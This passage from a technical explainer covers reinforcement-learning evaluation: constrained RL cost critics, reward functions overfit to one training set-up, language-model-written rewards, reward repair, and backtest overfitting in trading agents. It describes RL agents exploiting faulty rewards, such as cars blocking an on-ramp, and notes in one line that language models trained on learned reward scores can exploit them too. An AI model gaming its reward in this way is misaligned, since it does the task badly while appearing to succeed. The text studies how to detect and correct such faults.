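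A limit also makes overestimation more harmful. Vamplew and colleagues tested this with a submarine that can make ten trips, each with a different balance of time and treasure. Adding the same error to every estimate changed which trip looked best when there was a time limit, but not when time and treasure had fixed weights. In one case, the limit was 13 steps, and a trip worth 18.5 in treasure took 14. Overestimating both scores by 2.5 made the trip appear to take 11.5 steps, and it rose from eighth place to first.

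### Constraints with a learned penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. The agent maximises its positive reward while keeping its average cost C at or below a limit d. Most methods do this by learning a penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises

reward − λ (C − d)

and after each policy update, the algorithm changes the weight:

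λ ← max( 0, λ + η (C − d) )

The penalty rises when the robot exceeds the collision limit and falls when it stays below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods usually train separate reward and cost critics. The engineer no longer has to guess a penalty weight, but still has to decide how many collisions are acceptable.

The cost critic is prone to underestimating costs, a dangerous form of overconfidence. The policy tries to minimise the critic's estimates, so the selection effect pushes them down instead of up. If both ways from the junction truly cost 10 and the estimates are again wrong by 1 in either direction, the lower estimate averages 9.5. The robot will then have more collisions than predicted. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found severe underestimation of costs in a constrained version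 of SAC, which also often exceeded its cost limits.

They also explain why a cost critic needs to be more accurate than a reward critic. Reward estimates can all be too high and still rank the actions correctly, but the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 25 collisions per episode and the robot has 28. If the critic predicts 22, the algorithm will lower the penalty when it should raise it.

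Their remedy trains several cost critics and uses

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

For example, if five critics predict costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, the average is 24 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The average is below a limit of 25, but with k = 0.5 the cautious estimate is 25.4, so the penalty rises. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a similar estimate for agents that learn only from recorded data. A cautious estimate may rule out policies that are actually safe, so Wu and colleagues add a term that reduces swings near the limit. This lets the agent gather more data there, which brings the critics' predictions closer together. Their method broke the limit less during training and eventually performed about as well as leading methods that needed much more experience. The critics all train on the same data, though, so they could share an error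 that their disagreement doesn't reveal.

Another option is to set the penalty from the collisions the robot has had. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) does this because errors in the cost critic had prevented its agents from learning safe policies. Markowitz and colleagues likewise use the average cost from the latest stretch of training. Using observed collisions also avoids comparing a discounted prediction with an undiscounted limit. For 25 collisions spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a correct critic with γ = 0.99 would predict a discounted total of only about 2.5.

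The penalty can also swing back and forth. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes how it falls once the robot is within the limit, which lets the reward term pull the robot back over. The paper's method looks for small changes to the robot's action that would lower the predicted cost, and trains the policy towards them while the predicted cost exceeds the limit. This reduced violations and swings in several simulated tasks, with similar or better rewards. But the method still depends on the cost critic, and the paper describes its correction for the critic's average error as a heuristic. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead adjusts the penalty with a feedback controller, similar in principle to a thermostat, and also reports smaller swings in simulation.

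### Reporting progress and collisions separately

Agents with the same total score can behave very differently, however they were trained. In this invented example, a robot earns 1 point per goal and loses 0.1 per collision. At that penalty, the three robots have the same total score but very different collision rates.

| Robot | Goals | Collisions | Total, penalty 0.1 | Total, penalty 0.05 | Total, penalty 0.2 |
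|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Quick | 14 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Reckless | 20 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

The reckless robot ranks first if the penalty is halved and last if it is doubled. Readers can't tell from the total alone whether a ranking depends on the penalty. With the separate counts, they can recalculate the totals for a different penalty, although a robot trained with that penalty might behave differently.

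Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, recommend reporting the sum of each reward term over an episode separately. They trained two algorithms on four simulated bodies with a reward that combined the task and a set of safety constraints. Plotting the terms separately showed that the agents quickly began to take the constraints into account as their weight increased, but that too much weight greatly reduced performance on the task.

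Even separate averages can hide rare disasters. Two robots might both average ten collisions per episode, though one has ten in every episode and the other has none in nine episodes and 100 in the tenth. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore also suggest reporting results for different groups of situations and the average of the worst outcomes.

In Safety Gym with fixed penalties, OPAC² had much higher total rewards than SAC and TD3, but also higher collision costs. Its positive reward increased by a much larger proportion than its collision costs, so it did better under the weights that Markowitz and colleagues chose. An engineer designing a robot to work near people might reasonably give collisions more weight, so the separate figures for reward and collisions matter.

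## Reward functions tuned to one training set-up

Engineers mostly choose the weights on progress and collisions by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the reward. This search can fit the reward to the algorithm, settings and training length the engineer used, so that it works badly with others. It can also produce a reward whose best policy isn't what the engineer wanted, in which case a better learner makes the behaviour worse. Both problems lead the agent to do the task badly, but they need different fixes.

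### Why designers add terms to a sparse reward

A reward that matches the task exactly is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that has never succeeded gets no signal about which actions bring it closer to success. Designers therefore add terms for partial progress, which is called reward shaping.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined the reward by trial and error, and 15 had shaped it. Seven had changed it because the agent was exploiting a loophole, and 13 because the agent's performance had levelled off too low. Closing a loophole corrects the description of the task, but a change that gets an agent past a plateau helps one particular learner and can fit the reward to that learner.

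Shaping need not change the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if the added term is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. This is the safe form of bonus from the column example. Over an episode of T moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ Φ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

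because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best one stays best.

Suppose the designer sets the potentials of the column's upper, middle and lower cells to their true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With γ = 0.9, every move down then scores exactly 0. Moving up from the upper cell ends the episode in the top cell, which has a potential of 0, so that move scores 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. Moving up from the middle and lower cells scores −0.17 and −0.19. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake from a single step. A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues describe how to build one from distances or subgoals.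 A bad guess may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent trained with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The shaping bonus therefore acts like initial Q-value estimates, which experience then corrects.

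Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added term can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent with limited training may not find that policy. The term also has to use the agent's discount factor. If a designer writes it with γ = 0.99 and someone else trains with 0.9, the potentials no longer cancel, and the agent gets some reward for staying in states with a high potential.

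### The definition of an overfit reward

Booth and colleagues define a set-up as a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to the set-ups it was tuned on if some rival r₂ exists such that

score of r₁ > score of r₂ in the tuning set-ups
score of r₁ < score of r₂ across the wider range of set-ups

The score is the agent's average result on the real task, not its return under r₁ or r₂. The definition is the usual one for image classifiers, with reward functions in place of classifiers and training set-ups in place of pictures. Whether a reward counts as overfit therefore depends on the range of set-ups the designer cares about. Fitting a reward closely to one set-up does little harm if the reward will only ever be used to train a single robot with one algorithm.

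### 5,196 rewards for the same task

To measure how common this is, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, with walls blocking some routes. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which returns with a 10% probability on each step. The task score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

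A reward function here is a list of four numbers, one for each combination:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

Written as a reward function, the task is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The researchers gave each entry one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped reward functions that obviously favoured standing at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each one for 2,000 episodes and added up the task score over the whole of training, so a reward function ranked higher if agents learned the task quickly with it. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked all the reward functions again.

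Deep networks took too long to train for a search of this size, so for them the researchers compared 107 rewards written by human experts, using 5,000 episodes each. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two set-ups rank the rewards in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Set-ups compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
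| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Double DQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| Double DQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

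A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, the better of two rewards in one set-up is also better in the other only about 54% of the time. The correlation was highest between PPO and A2C, both policy-gradient methods. The results for algorithms are less certain than those for discount factors and learning rates, because a sample of 107 is too small to rule out a weak correlation for most pairs of algorithms.

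With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents scored an average of about 12,600 over 1,000 new runs at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, and about 94,300 at 0.8. This is probably because losing 1 point per step forever has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. If the agent's estimates start at 0, they have much further to fall at γ = 0.99 before it can tell good actions from bad ones.

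The order was reversed with [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], at about 99,100 for γ = 0.99 and 9,900 for γ = 0.5. With these rewards, the best policy itself depends on γ. A hungry and thirsty agent loses 0.05 per step, and drinking raises its loss to 0.1 until it reaches the food, which is at least five steps away on the larger grid. At γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for only 3% of its value. That is too little to make up for the extra loss, so the agent does best never to drink.

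The highest-ranked rewards were less specialised than the correlations suggest. The winner at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task reward multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. When Booth and colleagues retested it 1,000 times at γ = 0.8, it scored about 107,300, compared with 87,700 for the reward that had won there. At γ = 0.5 it did about as well as that setting's winner. The winners at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 had been chosen from 5,196 candidates based on ten runs each, so some of their lead was probably luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. But at a learning rate of 0.25, the rescaled task reward scored about 53,800, compared with 76,700 for the best reward found there.

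### Thirty experts and one hour

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards by hand. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward, but 97% of participants shaped it anyway. They tried 4.1 rewards each on average.

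To test for overfitting, the researchers trained new agents on every reward each person had tried, using three algorithms at standard settings. They counted a person's final reward as overfit if one the person had discarded scored at least 20,000 points higher with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit their reward by this measure. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with Double DQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

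The 68% figure is probably too high. A margin of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode, and each person's final reward was compared with several discarded ones under three algorithms, so it had many chances to fall short. The test also covers only half of the definition, since it shows that a discarded reward did better elsewhere but not that the final reward did better in the participant's own set-up.

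The researchers also tested whether each submitted reward described the task at all. They computed the best policy for each reward directly, without a learning agent, and compared its task score with the best possible one. In the easiest layouts, with food and water close together, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed when food and water were in opposite corners. So 16 people (53%) had written a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

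Participant P25 submitted the reward function [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. This ranking of individual states is sensible, but an agent that stands at the water and drinks collects about 0.3 per step without ever eating.

In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and an agent would be lucky to get there before its thirst returns.

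| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry only | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns, on average | 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Thirst returns just after a meal | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Total | 28 | 2.35 |

Drinking for the same 28 steps earns about 8.4. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, and changing the algorithm won't fix that. The bonus for entering the middle cell of the column has the same fault. With a potential that is higher when the agent isn't thirsty, the agent would have gained reward once for drinking and lost it when thirst returned.

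Most of the experts (83%) reasoned about how good each state was, as P25 did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main reason for the invalid rewards.

These results come from one small grid with four reward values and a task score that everyone could write down. Larger tasks have many more reward terms to tune, which could make overfitting worse, but their designers also have more than an hour to work on them. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about professional practice. The computed rankings are better evidence that the problem exists, because they show that overfitting is possible even with only four reward values.

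### Language models that write the reward

Engineers can now use a language model for the trial and error of designing rewards. In the best-known method, Eureka, the model takes a description of the task and the simulator's source code and writes several reward functions as short programs. A separate agent trains on each one. Eureka keeps the reward function whose agent does the task best, gives the model a record of how each reward term changed during training, and prompts it for improved versions.

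*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes BIRD, a benchmark for such methods. In one example, a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and PPO trained an agent on each for a million steps. The agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

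The BIRD team tested 30 design choices from this literature and from their own ideas, on nine tasks with five runs per condition. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model a history of its last four turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- judging each reward by whether the agent succeeds at the task
- keeping the checkpoint with the highest return under the agent's own reward, instead of the last one

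The last of these guards against training for too long, since an agent's return can rise and then fall before training ends. It doesn't need the real task score, but it can't help if the reward itself is wrong, because the checkpoint that best exploits the reward will also have the highest return. Because 30 choices were tested, one of the four could also have passed by chance.

Agents' results improved without the generated rewards getting closer to the ones experts had written for these benchmarks. BIRD measured the distance between each generated reward and the benchmark's own with a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance was already 0.2 to 0.3 after the first round, and it rose slightly over five rounds while the agents improved. The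 distance also didn't predict an agent's score. The search seems to find rewards that are easier for the agent to learn from, which is useful but is also how a reward becomes fitted to one learner. BIRD used a fixed learning algorithm for each group of tasks, so it doesn't show whether the winning rewards would work with a different one.

The experts' rewards also have faults. In HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, and its reward combines posture, speed and low effort. Of 67 filmed policies, nine earned more than 75% of the full reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural, with flailing limbs instead of a recognisable gait. The team also wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned a comparable reward, so the fault lies in the reward rather than the learning algorithm. In another simulation, a robot scored well at scratching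 a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Only two people rated the videos, both members of the team. They didn't know which method had produced each video, but they knew the purpose of the study. Across all the benchmarks, they agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the agent had completed the task (0.83). For the humanoid videos, however, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so other raters would probably agree about those.

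### Rewards that suit one stage of training

A reward can also be tuned to how much the agent has already learned. Wu, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *RHYVE* (April 2026) by copying a partly trained agent several times, training each copy briefly on a different reward, and scoring all the copies on the real task. Because the copies started out identical, differences in their scores came from the rewards and from chance.

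The main task, in which a simulated robot arm works on a cabinet, was used to compare a dense reward for partial progress with a reward closer to the real task. Early in training, the comparison was unstable or favoured the dense reward. Later, the reward closer to the real task consistently did better. An engineer who had chosen between them early could have picked the wrong one for the rest of the run.

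Wu and colleagues therefore started with the dense reward and switched to the task reward after a warm-up. The table gives average success over eight runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Best success during training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
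| Switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then potential-based shaping | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The extra training in the second row matches the computing time used to compare rewards. It closed most of the gap in best success but none of the gap at the end, when every group's success had fallen below half its peak. In the last row, the potential was the critic's estimates from before the switch. This shaped reward has the same optimal policy as the task reward, but the agents still ended up far worse than those that switched without shaping, perhaps because the old estimates were misleading.

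The right moment to switch also depends on the set-up. A short warm-up raised the best success from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards written by a language model, but helped much less with another set. Every method reached the maximum in a ball-balancing task and failed in a cube-stacking task, so the evidence for this schedule is limited to one task. Results also varied widely between runs.

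In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has an expert repeatedly redesign the reward to suit the learner's current policy. The reward is deliberately fitted to one learner, which does no harm if the designer keeps the real task separate from the temporary rewards and makes sure that each reward still leads the learner towards that task.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

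When a reward is wrong for every learner, the designer has to change what it pays for. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this by keeping the designer's reward and learning a correction g:

repaired reward = designer's reward + g

In one of their tasks, self-driving cars share a motorway with other traffic. The designer's reward is the average speed, and the agent learns to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic down. The method shows an evaluator two episodes, one from this agent and one from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. The evaluator says which is better, and a network learns a correction that makes the repaired reward agree. The probability of preferring the first episode is taken to be

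1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two episodes' returns under the repaired reward.

Suppose blocking the ramp earns a reward of 12, normal driving earns 10, and the evaluator prefers normal driving. The correction could raise the reward for normal driving or lower the reward for blocking. Raising the reward for normal driving would also reward any mistakes the reference policy makes, so the method penalises changes to the preferred episode's reward and mostly lowers the reward for blocking. When the designer's reward already ranks two episodes correctly, another penalty keeps the correction close to 0.

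The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a toy gardening task, each with a reward known to cause reward hacking. Within the number of comparisons they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, on all four tasks. Each result averages only three runs. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method works with human judgements.

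The repaired rewards also worked for new agents trained from different random seeds. With longer training, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The insulin repair had removed the faults that agents could find within the original training length, but agents that trained for longer evidently found more. Language models trained against learned reward scores face the same problem on a larger scale.

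### Telling the two faults apart

P25's fault would show up as reward hacking in the three-part gap described at the beginning. The problem of a reward fitted to another learner may not show up in that gap, because an agent that can't learn from its reward earns little reward and also does the task badly.

Comparing the agent with a policy that is known to do the task well separates the cases. The designer needs to score both policies under the designed reward, with the same discount factor:

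| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The agent does the task worse but earns more reward | The reward is wrong, and better learners will exploit it too |
| The agent does the task worse and earns less reward | The agent has failed to learn from this reward, and another algorithm or more training may succeed |

The second result doesn't prove that the reward is sound, since a stronger learner might still find a way to exploit it. The comparison also has to use a trained agent, because random behaviour rarely finds the exploits that training does. The BIRD team tried screening rewards before training by checking that each scored an expert policy higher than a random one, and the check rejected none of about 600 candidates.

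The discount factor complicates the distinction because it affects which policy is best. With the same reward, agents learned to eat at γ = 0.99 but learned never to drink at γ = 0.5, so that reward suits only the longer planning horizon. A paper that publishes a reward should therefore also report the discount factor.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that the agent learns from. Engineers can then tune the learning reward for each algorithm, as they would a learning rate, and judge every agent by the task reward. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer. If a team tunes a reward while using a new component and then removes the component to see what it contributed, performance may drop only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. Tuning the reward separately for each version, with the same number of attempts, would show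 how much the component itself adds.

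## Trading agents chosen on past prices

A game designer can generate thousands of new levels, but each market has only one price history. Developers backtest a trading agent by replaying that history. They often train many agents and keep the one with the best backtest score, which is biased upward because it is the highest of many noisy scores. This makes the developer overconfident about the agent, regardless of what the agent's critic predicts. Markets also change, so an agent that has learned a real pattern can still lose money once the pattern disappears.

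The reward adds more choices. Profit alone ignores risk, so designers usually subtract penalties, as in *PPO-HRAP* (2026):

reward = return − drawdown penalty − target penalty − turnover penalty

A drawdown is a fall from the portfolio's highest value so far. The target penalty discourages holdings that don't suit current market conditions, and the turnover penalty discourages frequent trading, which costs fees. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) used an 11-term reward for a currency-trading agent. Adding penalties didn't consistently improve the results, which covered only the training data. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava and Aryan, 2025) proposes a grid search over the weights of a four-term reward. Five values for each weight would give 625 reward functions,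 and training ten agents on each would give 6,250 candidates.

Candidate agents can perform very differently by chance. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) describes a PPO learner that searches for trading signals. Changing only its random seed moved its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) from 1.33 to −3.06 on the same held-out period. The average over three seeds was about −0.76, so a developer who reported only the best run would make a losing method look profitable.

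### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate how often picking the best past performer leads to a poor choice. Their procedure uses each candidate's profits and losses over the same record:

1. Cut the record into an even number of equal blocks, S.
2. Take half of the blocks as the selection set and the rest as the test set.
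3. Find the agent that did best on the selection set.
4. Find that agent's rank among all the agents on the test set.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the selected agent falls below the median on the test set.

Suppose three agents earned these profits, in per cent, over four blocks:

| Agent | A | B | C | D |
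|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Early | 6 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Patchy | 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. The next table adds up the profits in each half.

| Selection set | Best agent there | Test set | Its rank on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Steady (5) | C, D | First (5) |
| A, C | Steady (6) | B, D | Second (4) |
| A, D | Early (6) | B, C | Last (−4) |
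| B, C | Steady (5) | A, D | Second (5) |
| B, D | Patchy (7) | A, C | Last (−1) |
| C, D | Steady (5) | A, B | First (5) |

The selected agent comes last in two of the six splits, so the probability is 33%. It lands exactly on the median in two others. Bailey and colleagues turn each rank r among N agents, counted from the worst, into a logit:

ω = r / (N + 1), logit = ln( ω / (1 − ω) )

An agent ranked at the median has a logit of 0. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) counts every logit of 0 or less as overfitting, which would raise the answer here to 67%. The two methods agree when the number of agents is even, because no agent can rank exactly in the middle. Three agents are too few with either method. Bailey and colleagues recommend far more than ten candidates for measuring probabilities near 10%.

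They also suggest 16 blocks for most uses, which gives 12,870 splits. Two selection sets picked at random share four of their eight blocks on average, so the splits aren't independent tests. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for this overlap, which makes the results of different splits highly correlated.

### What the probability measures

Bailey and colleagues tried the method on simulated strategies. All but one had a Sharpe ratio of exactly 0 over the whole record, and the researchers varied the ratio of the remaining one.

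| Sharpe ratio of the remaining strategy | 100 strategies, 1,000 days | 200 strategies, 1,000 days | 100 strategies, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 1 | 70–80% | 75–85% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 0–4% |

Choosing among more strategies raises the probability of overfitting, and a longer record lowers it if one strategy really is better. The top row is an extreme case because every strategy there had the same result over the full record, so any strategy that did well in the first half had to do badly in the second.

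They also tested 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on certain days of the month. On random prices, the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 55%. After they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

The method tests the choice among candidates but can't show whether training fitted each candidate to the record. If the agents trained on all the blocks, they may have memorised both halves, so the profits should come from periods the agents didn't train on. Developers must also include every agent they tried, because leaving out the failures changes the ranks.

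Equally skilled agents will swap places at random, so a high probability doesn't prove that the agents are bad. The probability can be low even if every agent loses money, because the same agent can stay the best of them. Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for the agent with the lowest probability, which would overfit the test itself.

### Ten cryptocurrencies in 2022

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022), Gort, Liu and colleagues applied the test to agents that traded ten cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, using prices at five-minute intervals. The reward was the change in the portfolio's value minus a 0.3% fee on each trade. The researchers trained and selected agents on prices from February to April 2022, then tested them on prices from 1 May to 27 June, when the market crashed twice.

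For each method, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and discount factor, and rejected the method's agent if the probability of overfitting was 10% or more. Their preferred method split the training period into five blocks and validated each combination of settings on every pair of blocks, training on the other three. For comparison, they trained PPO agents with walk-forward validation, which validates on a later period, and with K-fold validation, which holds out each of five blocks in turn.

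| Agent or benchmark | Probability of overfitting | Verdict | Return in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, combinatorial splits | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten | – | – | −47.8% |
| S&P cryptocurrency index | – | – | −50.8% |

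Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns. Their preferred agent lost the least, but the K-fold agent lost 21 points more despite having almost the same probability of overfitting. Two of the three accepted agents also lost more than the rejected walk-forward agent. With five agents and a single two-month test, these results provide little evidence on whether the 10% threshold helps.

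The test period wasn't fully unseen either. The agents sold everything when a volatility index passed about 90. Gort and colleagues set that threshold from the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, an average nobody could have known on 1 May. They also averaged each candidate's validation returns across splits before computing the probability. This mixes returns from different dates, so the blocks in that calculation no longer represent separate market conditions.

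### A hundred agents and 103 stocks

*Beyond Model Capacity* (Lin, Yeh and Kao, November 2026) describes a much larger test, with 100 PPO agents trained to hold 15 of 103 Taiwanese stocks. The agents trained on prices from 2016 to 2021, the researchers selected checkpoints using data from 2022 to 2024, and the test ran from January 2025 to July 2026.

Buying all 103 stocks and holding them returned 240% in the test period. The median agent returned 190%, and only 29 of the 100 agents beat buy-and-hold. Lin and colleagues also drew 200 random portfolios that traded as often as the agents and paid the same costs. The median random portfolio returned 189%. Only 12% of the random portfolios beat buy-and-hold, but an agent picked at random did better than a random portfolio only 51% of the time, with a 95% interval of 43% to 59%.

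Tuning the settings improved the validation results much more clearly than the test results. Lin and colleagues tried changes to eight settings, then trained another 100 agents with the best change, a higher learning rate. The median validation return, relative to a simple benchmark, rose from 6.0 to 13.3 points. In the test, 35 agents beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 before, a difference that chance could easily explain.

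Luck had also inflated the winner's lead during tuning. With five runs per setting, the winner was 13.4 points ahead of the original settings, but rerunning the original settings produced a lead of 8.2 points. Five runs with the same random seed still had test returns up to 390 points apart, because the order of calculations on the graphics processor can vary.

However, overfitting isn't the main explanation for the agents' poor returns. Even on the training years, and under their own reward, they scored worse than a typical portfolio of 15 randomly chosen stocks held without trading. More than half of that gap came from trading costs. The network could represent a better policy. When Lin and colleagues trained it to imitate a rule that buys recent winners, 25 of 32 runs beat buy-and-hold, although the researchers had chosen the rule knowing that it worked in the test period. Training eight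 of these imitators further with PPO lowered their score under the reward that PPO was supposed to maximise.

*FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether success on past prices carries over to other markets. The study used four trading agents built on language models, which search for signals but don't train by reinforcement learning. The researchers ranked the agents on prices from 2020 to 2026, then ran them through nine invented futures, each with a different crisis. The median rank correlation between past and future was −0.8, and the past winner came first in only one future. Four agents are too few to show that past rankings are generally misleading, and the futures are stress scenarios rather than forecasts. But a portfolio that regularly returned to equal weights beat the agents in 31 of the 36 runs, so their complexity added little.

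### Three ways to split a price history

The simplest test holds out one period, usually the most recent, but a single period covers only one kind of market. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026), PPO agents trained with 21 seeds beat buy-and-hold only during the market recovery of 2020–2021. A test confined to those years would have made them look successful. Bailey and colleagues add that developers usually know how the market moved in the held-out period, and that the result doesn't account for how many candidates they tried.

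Walk-forward validation repeats the test over successive periods. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) trains an agent on 36 months of data, uses the next six months to select a version, and tests it on the six after that. The window then moves forward six months. After 22 rounds, the test periods cover 2014 to 2024 without overlapping. This closely resembles real use, where a developer retrains on recent data and then trades.

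Total profit can still depend on one good period. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested a simple rule, not a learning agent, that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The rule made $13,794 in the first test year and lost $391 and $2,796 in the next two. The total profit of about $10,600 doesn't show that two of the three years lost money, so developers should report each period separately.

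Combinatorial splits test more combinations of periods. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) cuts the record into ten blocks and tests on eight at a time, which gives 45 splits. Each block is tested in 36 of them, so the results can be assembled into 36 complete test histories. But many of these splits train on later prices and test on earlier ones, which no investor can do. Deep reinforcement learning also needs a new training run for every split. Combinatorial splits are therefore better for checking whether a choice among candidates is stable, while walk-forward validation is better for estimating how the chosen method would have performed in use.

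Information can leak between adjacent periods under any of these methods. If a reward depends on the price ten days later, the rewards for the last ten training days before a test period depend on test prices. Purging removes those days from training. In combinatorial splits, a training block can also follow a test block, so an agent that sees the last 20 days of prices would see test prices at the start of that training block. An embargo prevents this by leaving out some days after the test block.

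Sheppert (2026), in *The GT-Score*, leaves 30 days between training and validation. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) also warns about positions carried over from one period to the next, since a test can then start with profits or losses from earlier trades. If removing a block leaves a gap in the training data, the developer should end the episode at the gap, or the agent will train on a price jump that never happened.

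### What no split can detect

If all the price data comes from one kind of market, so does the data in every split. An agent trained and tested only on rising prices can therefore pass all 12,870 splits and still fail the first time the market crashes.

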